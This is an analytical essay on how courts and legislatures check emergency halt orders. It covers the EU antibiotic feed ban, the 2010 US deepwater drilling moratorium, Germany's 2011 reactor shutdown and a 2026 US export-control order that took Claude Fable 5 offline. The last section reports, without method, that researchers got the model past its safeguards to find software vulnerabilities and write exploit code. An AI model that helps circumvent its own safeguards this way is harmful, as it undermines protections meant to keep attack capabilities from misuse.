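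He then weighed the companies' losses against public health and gave health priority. It was enough that he could not rule out resistance spreading from animals to people. The court's later judgment applied a higher standard, under which a merely conceivable risk does not justify a ban. A judge who has to decide quickly would understandably ask for less, but this means officials have the least to prove at the stage that matters most to a company losing sales.

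Pfizer appealed against the refusal to suspend the ban and lost in November 1999. At Pfizer's request, the court gave the main case priority as far as the volume of documents allowed. The hearing took place in July 2001, and the judgment came almost three years and eight months after Pfizer had filed. The deadline for re-examining the ban, one of the reasons for refusing a suspension, had passed more than twenty months before the judgment. If the court had ruled for Pfizer, the company would have had to win back farmers who had managed without its product for over three years.

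### A withdrawal that the court annulled

Less than three months after *Pfizer*, another chamber of the same court ruled against the Commission in *Artegodan*. The case concerned five appetite suppressants, including amfepramone, which the German company Artegodan sold as Tenuate Retard. In 1996 the Commission had changed some terms of their authorisations but left the drugs on sale. In March 2000 it ordered member states to withdraw them. Artegodan sued within three weeks, and Germany withdrew the company's authorisation in April, according to an advocate general's opinion on the legal database BAILII.

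The judges described the precautionary principle in stronger terms than they had in *Pfizer*. According to the European Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00*, the principle requires the authorities, rather than merely permitting them, to suspend or withdraw a medicine when there are serious doubts about its safety or efficacy. The court still annulled the Commission's withdrawals. The Commission and its expert committee had both acknowledged that their new conclusions used data "strictly identical" to those of 1996, and the assessment of acceptable risk had not changed either.

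The Council won and the Commission lost because of new evidence, not expert support. Although the Council had overridden the committee on virginiamycin, it had new material in the Danish reports, the rat experiment and a series of international recommendations. Scientists disagreed about how much this material proved, but the judges did not have to settle the disagreement. In *Artegodan*, the Commission had followed its committee on the appetite suppressants, but it had reversed itself on the same evidence, which judges can see without scientific training.

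In July 2003 the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Full Court)* (2003) upheld the annulment on appeal, on the ground that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawals. National authorities had granted the authorisations under their own procedures, and the court held that the Commission's 1996 changes had not turned them into authorisations it could withdraw. That was enough to decide the case, so the court did not rule on the point about unchanged evidence. *Artegodan* is therefore stronger authority against officials who exceed their legal powers than against those who change their minds without new data.

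Artegodan still struggled to recover its losses. Agence Europe's *Pharmaceutical firm Artegodan seeks damages for illegal removal of its anti-obesity medicine* (2006) reported that the company was claiming almost €1.5 million plus future marketing expenses. The General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) dismissed the claim in 2010. Salvatore (2010) explains in *Case T-429/05 Artegodan GmbH v. Commission* that an unlawful withdrawal does not by itself entitle a company to compensation.

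### Whether deferential review is a check

A critic can say that this kind of review leaves judges with almost nothing to decide. Officials choose how much risk is acceptable, which measure to take and, within limits, which facts to believe. Pfizer lost even though the official scientific committee largely agreed with it, and Alpharma lost even though the committee had never considered its product. A competent official who wants a ban can probably find enough studies to make it look reasonable.

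The usual reply is that review forces officials to put their evidence and reasons on the record, and *Pfizer* supports it. The judges sent the parties written questions and told several of them to produce documents. At the hearing they asked the Council and the Commission for more, and Pfizer could comment on what they handed over. An official acting only on a hunch would have had no evidence to give the court. The published judgment also reproduces the committee's unfavourable conclusions at length, so any voter or member of parliament can see that ministers overrode their experts and can ask them why. Judges have good reason to go no further, because deciding for themselves how much risk was acceptable would take a political choice away from people who answer for it politically.

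The reply is convincing about arbitrary decisions but much less so about mistaken ones. Judges who apply this test can catch a ban that has no scientific assessment behind it, or one that officials imposed for a hidden purpose. They will probably miss a ban imposed by officials who considered all the evidence but gave too much weight to an experiment on rats. The benefit to the public also depends on whether officials disclose their evidence. Denmark sent its rat study to Pfizer and to other governments, so the company could answer it. If officials had kept the study secret, as they might with evidence about a dangerous AI model, neither Pfizer nor the public could have judged the reasons for the ban.

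Even a perfect court review would have come too late for Pfizer, and the Council could have done more than the court to have the ban reconsidered sooner. Its regulation required the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, but the ban would continue if the Commission did nothing. If the ban had instead expired on that date unless ministers renewed it, they would have had to defend it on the latest evidence, more than twenty months before the court ruled on the old evidence.

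## The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling in the United States

In June 2010, companies serving the American offshore oil industry took fifteen days to win a court order against a halt to deepwater drilling, compared with the more than three and a half years Pfizer waited for a judgment on the European feed ban. Twenty days after the order, the government imposed a new halt on the same rigs, with the same end date.

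### From one blowout to a whole industry

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil escaped from the well, almost 5,000 feet underwater, for nearly three months. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and blades meant to close a well in an emergency, had apparently failed, and nobody yet knew why.

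President Barack Obama gave Ken Salazar, the secretary of the interior, thirty days to report on what further precautions offshore drilling needed. Salazar published his report on 27 May and ordered the halt the next day. He relied on the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which lets the Interior Department suspend operations that threaten "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. The department's regulations also allow a suspension when one is needed to install safety equipment.

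The order stopped the drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific for six months, though wells already producing oil could continue. In a notice to the industry, the department defined deep water as more than 500 feet. Operators had to stop work on 33 wells and could not get permits for new ones. The Gulf's deep water had roughly 4,500 active leases at the time, according to the final appeal opinion in the case that followed, *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013).

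Salazar gave his reasons in a one-page memorandum. He found that new deepwater wells posed an "unacceptable threat" and that operators needed more safety equipment. He did not explain why an accident on one BP well revealed a danger on other companies' rigs.

### The experts who had not agreed

The report's executive summary recommended the moratorium and then stated that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed the report's recommendations. Five of the seven publicly rejected a blanket moratorium, as did three other experts the department had consulted. The experts had reviewed 22 safety recommendations in the body of the report, which did not include the moratorium. Accounts differ on what else they saw. The court that heard the case found that the draft they reviewed had proposed a narrower pause, on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, but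 one of the experts told investigators that nobody had discussed the proposed moratorium with the reviewers.

Members of Congress asked the department's Inspector General to find out whether officials had deliberately misused the experts' names. The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) concluded that a White House edit had created the false impression that the experts had peer-reviewed the moratorium. In the department's draft, the sentence about peer review was on the second page, directly after a list of the safety recommendations. At 2:13 a.m. on 27 May, a White House aide emailed back a version with that sentence directly after the moratorium.

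Every department official whom investigators interviewed denied intending to imply that the experts had peer-reviewed the moratorium. Salazar had apologised to the experts, and those who spoke to investigators were willing to call it a mistake, although one said he did not know. The acting Inspector General's covering memorandum, *Report of Investigation* (Kendall, 2010), concluded that the department had "not definitively violated" the law on the quality of official information. However, the public could not see all the evidence, because the department claimed privilege for the emails. In April 2011 the House Natural Resources Committee requested documents about the edits, and it later complained that the department had failed to comply in any meaningful way.

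Salazar's counsellor told the investigators that the moratorium was a policy decision by the secretary and the president, which is a respectable basis for a halt in a democracy. But the mistake mattered even if it was innocent, because anyone who read Salazar's summary would have thought that the experts supported him. The Council of the European Union, by contrast, had overridden its scientists openly, so Pfizer could attack its reasons. Two of the reviewers also told investigators that the department should have sought expert review of such a sweeping measure before adopting it.

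### Why the judge stopped the order

Hornbeck Offshore Services owned ships that supplied the rigs, and it had contracts with nearly all the operators of the 33 wells. It sued on 7 June, and about forty other companies joined the case. Judge Martin Feldman held a hearing in New Orleans on 21 June and granted a preliminary injunction the next day, 25 days after Salazar's order. Like a stay, the injunction barred the department from enforcing the moratorium while the case continued.

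Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, Feldman could ask only whether Salazar had examined the relevant evidence and connected it rationally to his decision. Feldman also had to judge the decision on the record that existed when Salazar made it, not on explanations government lawyers supplied later. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010), he found gaps at almost every step of Salazar's reasoning.

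The order did not explain its 500-foot limit, and the report described the special risks of drilling below 1,000 feet without mentioning 500. The government did have a reason, which was that drilling in more than 500 feet of water requires a floating rig. The report also contained no analysis of the dangers on the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. It gave no timetable for the new safety measures, so it did not explain why the halt should last six months. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered a milder measure, such as suspending each rig until it met the new requirements. In 1983, the Supreme Court had overturned an agency decision for ignoring an obvious alternative.

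Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. He argued in the group's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. Guest's version is better, but it works only because all 747s share a design. The government could treat the 33 rigs as a fleet only if they had enough equipment and planning in common, and Salazar had not addressed whether they did in May.

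Feldman was less persuasive about the test data. Government lawyers had submitted a study in which shear rams, the blades that cut through the drill pipe to seal a well, failed on three of six rigs at a given pressure. In a follow-up study, the rams failed to cut 7.5 per cent of 214 pipe samples. Feldman said it was "incomprehensible" how these results could show that the equipment was unreliable at 500 feet. But a regulator could reasonably worry about such failure rates in an emergency device, and Feldman came close to weighing the technical evidence himself. The legal scholar Holly Doremus thought he was wrong to block the order and the appeal court was wrong to leave it blocked (Doremus (2010), in *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again*).

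Feldman was also much quicker than the judge in Pfizer's case to accept that the companies needed immediate relief. He found it enough that Hornbeck and the others were losing contracts and that rigs might leave for other parts of the world. He reasoned that a probably unlawful order could not justify such losses, and he did not weigh them against the harm a second blowout would cause.

### The second suspension

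Salazar announced on the day of the injunction that he would issue a new order, and he repeated this to a Senate subcommittee the next day. An assistant secretary told industry representatives the same thing at a meeting the following week. One industry lawyer there took this as a signal that companies should not spend money on restarting work.

The government also asked the federal appeal court for the region, the Fifth Circuit, to suspend the injunction. On 8 July a divided panel refused because the department had not shown that drilling was about to resume. The warnings about a second order had probably helped keep the rigs idle, which weakened the government's case for suspending the injunction. Because of those warnings, the companies also gained little from the injunction.

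On 12 July Salazar withdrew the May order and replaced it with a 22-page document, the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*. He defined the new halt by the type of blowout preventer and rig, so the dispute over depth no longer applied. He gave three reasons for the halt: investigators needed time to learn what had caused the accident, the industry had no reliable way to contain a deepwater blowout, and the BP spill was using up the ships and equipment that a second spill would require.

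The memorandum also supplied the missing evidence that the problems extended beyond one rig. Very few companies made blowout preventers, they used largely standard components, and new tests had found faults in the preventers on the relief wells BP was drilling. A congressional subcommittee had reviewed the spill plans of BP and four other major oil companies and found the others no better prepared than BP. BP had claimed in March that it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day, but by early July its skimmers were averaging fewer than 900.

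Salazar acknowledged that inspectors had found no violations on 27 of the 29 rigs they visited after the accident, but answered that the Deepwater Horizon had passed its last inspections too, so a clean inspection under the old rules proved little. He considered and rejected three alternatives. One was an early exit for lower-risk drilling, which he rejected because he did not yet know enough to set the conditions for it. He promised that any extension would come in a new order with its own reasons and a definite end date.

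His reasoning was precautionary in the permissive sense, since he treated ignorance of the cause as a danger in itself. That argument could justify a halt for as long as an investigation lasted, which weakens it. He also weighed the certain losses from the moratorium against the damage from another blowout "if one were to occur", without estimating how likely that was, which is a similar weakness. The shortage of clean-up equipment was a better reason, because he could document it, it applied to every operator, and it would end when the spill did.

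The moratorium ended seven weeks early. BP contained the well on 15 July and sealed it permanently on 19 September, which freed equipment for other emergencies. The Department of the Interior issued stricter rules on well design and blowout preventers on 30 September, and the large oil companies committed $1 billion to a containment system. In the department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, Salazar accepted these changes as sufficient. He lifted the moratorium on 12 October, but each operator had to prove that it could get containment equipment promptly, and its chief executive had to certify that it complied with the rules. By December industry groups were complaining of a "de facto" moratorium because the department was slow to issue permits.

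### The economic cost

IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* records that Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana told the president's commission on the spill that the moratorium had created "a second economic disaster". A U.S. Senate committee held three hearings on the moratorium's economic effects. At the third, the administration presented its own estimate of 8,000 to 12,000 lost jobs in an inter-agency report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010).

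The range depends heavily on an assumption by the government's economists. According to Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium*, the standard method gave almost 20,000 job losses, and the economists assumed that the true effect was only 40 to 60 per cent as large. The Interior Department had predicted 23,000 in July. Later data cannot easily isolate the moratorium's effect, because the spill, a huge clean-up operation and the moratorium affected the same coast in the same months. Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, estimated their combined net effect.

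### Correction or evasion

Government lawyers argued that the second order had made Hornbeck's case moot, since the order it challenged no longer existed. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana refused to dismiss the case. The government cited 618 new documents, but Judge Feldman gave more weight to the companies' reply that Salazar could have found nearly everything in his July memorandum before 28 May. He worried that agencies might withdraw and reissue decisions to avoid court review. Four weeks later, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal because it found the injunction "legally and practically dead". Hornbeck had not challenged the second order, so its case produced no ruling on whether that order was lawful.

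Hornbeck then asked for its legal costs. In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt of court, finding that each step it had taken after the injunction "showcases its defiance", according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). He later awarded Hornbeck about $530,000. The appeal court reversed the contempt finding by two votes to one. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) repeats an earlier description of the finding as "beyond the pale". In the revised opinion of April 2013, Judge Leslie Southwick agreed that the department had set out to avoid the effect of the injunction. But Feldman had blocked the first order only because Salazar had failed to explain it, and nothing in the injunction forbade a new order, even an identical one. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that the decision might encourage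 others to find creative ways around court orders.

The second moratorium arguably evaded the court's ruling, because Salazar announced the result before he had gathered the new evidence. Hornbeck won in court, but its customers' rigs still stood idle. However, when a court finds only that an agency failed to explain its decision, the agency is free to try again. For everyone except Hornbeck and its customers, the second moratorium was better than the first, because it gave reasons that the public could dispute and set a date by which the secretary had to justify any further halt. The lawsuit probably deserves much of the credit for these improvements.

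A developer facing repeated halt orders would need a different kind of protection. Southwick observed that this would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had found that the statute did not allow a six-month moratorium on all drilling. Hornbeck had made that argument, but the court never ruled on it. An agency can fix a poor explanation in twenty days but cannot give itself a power that the legislature withheld. A legislature that wants to prevent an agency from reissuing halts endlessly could therefore limit their total length. It could also require the agency to get the court's permission before replacing an order under review. Feldman thought the department should have asked for permission, and Southwick left the question undecided.

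## Germany's shutdown of nuclear reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 German ministers ordered the country's oldest nuclear reactors offline for three months, although nobody had found a new defect in them. Almost two years later a court held two of the orders unlawful. By then parliament had passed a law closing the same reactors permanently, and the Federal Constitutional Court later upheld most of it.

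### An order based on ignorance

According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), Germany's parliament decided in 2002 to end nuclear power. It limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce but set no closing dates. In late 2010, under a new government, it raised those limits enough to extend the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck Japan and caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima.

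Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that the government would suspend the extension for three months. This was legally awkward because the extension was an act of parliament, and some members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, warned of a breach of the constitution. Merkel explained the next day that the suspension would have forced only one reactor, Neckarwestheim 1, to close, because the others had not used up the electricity they were allotted in 2002. These details come from the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a committee of inquiry in the state parliament of Hesse.

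The federal environment ministry had meanwhile found another legal basis. Section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act lets the authority supervising a reactor order its operator to end a situation that breaches the law or the licence, or that may endanger life, health or property. According to the official guide *Enforcement of provisions*, the authority can require protective measures, restrict operation or suspend it. State ministries supervise the reactors, so on 16 March the federal ministry wrote to ask them to use section 19(3) against the seven oldest, and supplied the reasons.

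The ministry argued that the law required only a suspicion of danger, which existed whenever justified uncertainty meant that harm could not be completely ruled out. It called the shutdown an expression of "utmost precaution". Gerald Hennenhöfer, the official who proposed the legal basis, told the committee that the reason for the shutdown was ignorance of what had happened in Japan. For example, engineers everywhere might have been calculating earthquake resistance wrongly.

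The ministry's test takes the permissive version of the precautionary principle close to its limit, because it would justify a halt after nearly any serious accident abroad. Hennenhöfer's example is better than the test because a shared error in earthquake calculations would have been a specific danger that German engineers could look for.

On 18 March Hesse's environment ministry ordered the energy company RWE to shut down its reactor Biblis A, which stopped that night. The ministry also forbade RWE to restart Biblis B, which was already offline for maintenance.

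### Whether the government had to move so fast

Ministers had good reasons to hurry. Norbert Röttgen, the federal environment minister, told the committee that the government could not wait months for legislation if the assumptions behind the reactors' safety might be wrong. The orders lasted only three months and applied to reactors with designs from the 1970s. If the orders were a mistake, the companies would lose money, whereas a meltdown would do permanent damage. RWE itself said publicly that it was right to check what the accident meant for its plants. Opposition members in Hesse's parliament complained that the state minister had taken too long.

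The choice of reactors is harder to defend. The newer ones kept running during the same safety review, so the review did not in itself require a shutdown. Merkel said the checks on the older plants were so extensive that experts could do them best with the reactors off. But in its letter, the federal ministry identified no weakness in any particular reactor. It said only that questions about the scenarios engineers had planned for might arise especially at older plants.

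Another unit in the federal ministry had drafted fuller reasons for the shutdown, listing hazards to investigate, such as floods, plane crashes and long power failures. The unit's head, Gerrit Niehaus, expected the government to lose in court anyway, but thought it should make the best case it could. Hennenhöfer did not use the draft. He told the committee he had wanted the states to be honest about what they did not know and not to speculate.

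The government also ordered the shutdown before the experts had reported. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* criticised it for acting without independent regulatory advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a body of independent experts, completed its review in mid-May, but Hesse's head of nuclear supervision testified that the shutdown was still to continue unchanged until mid-June. A halt meant to allow time for learning should be able to end early once the experts have reported. But Merkel had said at the outset that the situation would be different after the three months, and that the government would use the time to plan a faster move to renewable energy. Safety was therefore probably not the only purpose.

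The need to act quickly does not excuse Hesse's failure to hear RWE. Niehaus had planned a hearing that would end at noon on Friday 18 March, the day Hesse issued its orders, and he thought officials could have dealt with the answers within hours. An official in Hesse spoke to the manager of Biblis by telephone at least twice that week, but testified that these calls were expressly not a hearing. Hesse also held no hearing afterwards, when there was no hurry.

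### A ruling after the orders had expired

In Germany, a lawsuit against an order like the one RWE received automatically suspends the order unless the authority demands immediate enforcement. Pfizer had no such protection in the European antibiotics case. According to Hesse's head of nuclear supervision, RWE could have filed a two-line claim on 18 March and kept Biblis A running.

RWE shut the reactor down and sued two weeks later, on 1 April. Hesse's ministry replied the same day. It acknowledged that RWE could now legally operate the reactor, but required notice of any restart and said it intended to order immediate enforcement if RWE tried. Hesse was deliberately waiting, on Hennenhöfer's advice, because Röttgen considered RWE's conduct politically important and wanted the company to take a position first.

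The automatic stay was of little use to RWE, which left the reactor off. Restarting would have cost money, and RWE's chief executive told the committee that a nuclear plant needs days or weeks of operation before it earns any. The company would also have been defying the government a few weeks after Fukushima, when a large majority of Germans wanted the reactors closed as soon as possible.

The orders expired on 18 June 2011, which left the court with nothing to cancel. RWE asked it instead to declare that the orders had been unlawful. In July 2012 the Hessian Administrative Court agreed to hear this claim, because RWE seriously intended to sue for damages and such a suit was not obviously hopeless. On 27 February 2013, more than twenty months after the orders had expired, it ruled for RWE on two independent grounds:

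1. Hesse's environment ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing.
2. The orders were also wrong in substance. The conditions of section 19(3) were not met, the ministry had not used its discretion properly, and the shutdown was disproportionate.

The second ground went further than the American ruling on deepwater drilling, because better drafting could not have cured it.

Hesse tried to appeal, but the Federal Administrative Court refused on 20 December 2013. The missing hearing was enough to support the judgment, so the federal judges did not examine the substance, including whether ignorance about a foreign accident can justify an order under section 19(3). In *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*, a note on this decision, the legal scholar Gärditz calls the moratorium hasty.

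The ruling came too late to restore a single day of operation, so it did not serve as a check on the shutdown itself. But it led RWE to sue Hesse and the federal government for about €235 million in August 2014. It also prompted Hesse's parliament to set up a committee of inquiry, which questioned Merkel, Röttgen and the state's ministers in public. The committee found it hard to establish who was responsible. Röttgen testified that the states had been free to choose their own reasons, while Hesse's former environment minister, Lucia Puttrich, testified that they had had no room to make their own decisions. Documents from 2011 support Puttrich's account, at least on the wording, because they show that Hennenhöfer had asked his staff whether the states could copy the federal reasons word for word, as the ministry had promised.

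Any temporary halt order can escape review if it expires before judges reach the case. A legislature could require a court to rule while the order is in force. It could also let developers challenge an expired order without first showing that they seriously intend to claim damages.

### Parliament's vote

The federal government decided on 30 May 2011 to permanently close eight reactors, the seven oldest and one other, according to a paper by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute. Parliament's law of 31 July took effect on 6 August. It closed the eight reactors at once, set closing dates for the others and cancelled the 2010 extension of reactor operating lives.

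E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, three of Germany's four largest energy suppliers, challenged the phase-out law through their nuclear subsidiaries. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld it. The judges held that parliament could treat Fukushima as a reason to speed up the phase-out "even without any new findings as to dangers".

Parliament could therefore close reactors permanently on evidence that had not justified Hesse's three-month order. The two results are consistent because a ministry using section 19(3) must show that the conditions parliament wrote into it are met, whereas parliament may change its mind about how much risk the country should accept. A legislature should decide on a halt that rests mainly on a changed attitude to risk rather than on new facts about a particular machine.

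The reactors had already been off since March when the federal parliament voted, which weakened the vote as a check on ministers. Members were deciding whether to let the reactors restart, which was much harder to defend to voters than leaving them off. Elected politicians also gave RWE little protection against a hasty decision. In Hesse, the opposition wanted RWE's Biblis plant closed immediately and permanently, and ministers later pointed out that a broad majority of the state parliament and the public had supported the shutdown. The federal parliament did prevent ministers from making a temporary halt permanent on their own authority, but only a court was likely to insist that an unpopular company get a hearing.

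### The duty to pay

The companies argued that the 2011 law amounted to expropriation and demanded large sums, as reported by Wehrmann (2016), in *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit*. The Federal Constitutional Court disagreed, because in German law an expropriation requires a transfer of property, and the state had acquired nothing. The judges added, however, that a law which deprives owners of specific property interests without such a transfer must meet stricter standards of proportionality, and always raises the question of compensation. They treated the companies' losses differently:

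| Loss | Did the constitution require a remedy? |
|---|---|
| The extra years granted in 2010 | No. The companies had limited grounds to expect that they would keep them. |
| Electricity allocated in 2002 that two companies could no longer produce within their own groups | Yes. They had a protected expectation of using it. |
| Investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension | Yes, if the investor's reliance was legitimate. |

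This division is sensible. A government that had to pay compensation whenever it withdrew a recent favour could hardly correct a mistake. But companies will not invest in safety equipment, or anything else, if parliament can encourage them to spend and then make the spending worthless a few months later. The environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, was relieved by the judgment and said that "demands for billions are now off the table", according to Seed Daily.

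The court left the closing dates in force and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to remedy the defects. Parliament passed an amendment that year, but it was to take effect only after the European Commission acted, and the Commission never gave a binding approval. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) said that such a condition must leave no doubt about when a law becomes binding, and held that the amendment had never entered into force.

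The judges also found that the compensation plan would not have been adequate. According to World Nuclear News' *Vattenfall proves German compensation plan is flawed*, the companies would have learned exactly how much compensation they would get only in 2023. Clean Energy Wire reports that the judges considered the conditions for payment unclear and thought that parts of the law could reduce a claim twice. They did not criticise the phase-out or its timetable. The government settled with the companies in 2021, ten years after the law that caused the losses.

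There is little evidence that the prospect of paying compensation restrained anyone in March 2011. Röttgen told the committee that he had not thought about damages, and Puttrich said she had seen no sign that RWE would claim any. Ministers do not pay compensation themselves, and payment may come due after they have left office. A duty to pay probably deters hasty halts only if officials have to estimate the cost before ordering one.

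Compensation was a better way to correct an unfair law. Judges are reluctant to restart a machine that might be dangerous. If the state must pay compensation, they can uphold the halt and still protect those who relied on the earlier rules. The main weakness of compensation was the delay. Large energy suppliers could afford to litigate for a decade, but a smaller company might have gone bankrupt. A legislature that creates a halt power could shorten the wait by specifying in advance which losses the state will cover, how officials will calculate them and when they must pay.

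## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control letter to halt two AI models already in use. As in Germany in 2011, officials relied on an existing statute and held no formal hearing. They withdrew the order a week after a lawsuit against it began.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one model, which can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive work. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards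 were good enough for a public release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that this covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, although the export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

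The letter did not order a shutdown, so no official had to justify one. But the government probably wanted the model shut down. An administration official told Axios the same day that it had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, though only for organisations the government had approved. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls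 on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic made several commitments in return. In the withdrawal letter, which Bloomberg's reporters saw, Lutnick said the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). It also agreed to report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). According to its own list, Anthropic will also give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will notify officials of significant bypasses and supply computing power for government testing and research.

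Some of these promises continue cooperation that began nearly two years earlier, and they may well be good policy. But an order that lasted 18 days helped produce commitments about models that do not exist yet, and Congress did not vote for any of those commitments. If a court later found the order unlawful, it could not easily undo promises that Anthropic had made voluntarily.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

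Officials gave several reasons for the order. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick warned in his letter of use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also complained of a loss of trust in the company.

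These reasons imply different end dates for the order. Engineers can fix a bypass, and officials can secure government networks. But foreign intelligence services will always want a powerful model, and only the officials can say when they trust a company again. Because the government did not settle on one reason, Anthropic could not know when the order would have served its purpose, and a judge could not have known either.

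David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a serious bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

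Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute, describes a much smaller problem. It says researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors, found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It calls this routine defensive work that its safeguards had blocked only out of caution. The day after the order, Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company thought the matter might be a "misunderstanding".

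Anthropic still trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but that it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, so its result needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, the order did little to protect against this particular bypass. One of the models that matched Fable 5 was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, which foreign intelligence services could have used instead. The government's better argument is that if researchers could get around one safeguard within days of the launch, someone else might find a way to the capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5. Anthropic says that probably no model can be made fully resistant to such techniques.

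That argument would support a short halt while testers looked for worse bypasses, but it cannot justify a halt that lasts until none exist. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, makes a related point in the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He thinks uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous, but also that no technical fix is permanent. Controls that are too strict are also risky, because they lead foreign buyers to choose other suppliers and other countries to develop their own technology. He offers no formula for balancing the two risks, so it is more important that whoever balances them has to explain the decision.

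Congress did get part of an explanation from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. According to S&P Global, Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from the same centre have tested both its old and new safeguards and consider them "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are compatible, since strong safeguards can have a gap, but nobody outside government can tell what the evaluation concluded without seeing it.

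### How an export law became a halt power

American export controls normally work from published rules, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can also write privately to a single company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation, so the bureau can use one to restrict an AI model as quickly as it could with an emergency order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule.

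The Commerce Department did not publish the letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the department's regulations, requires a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

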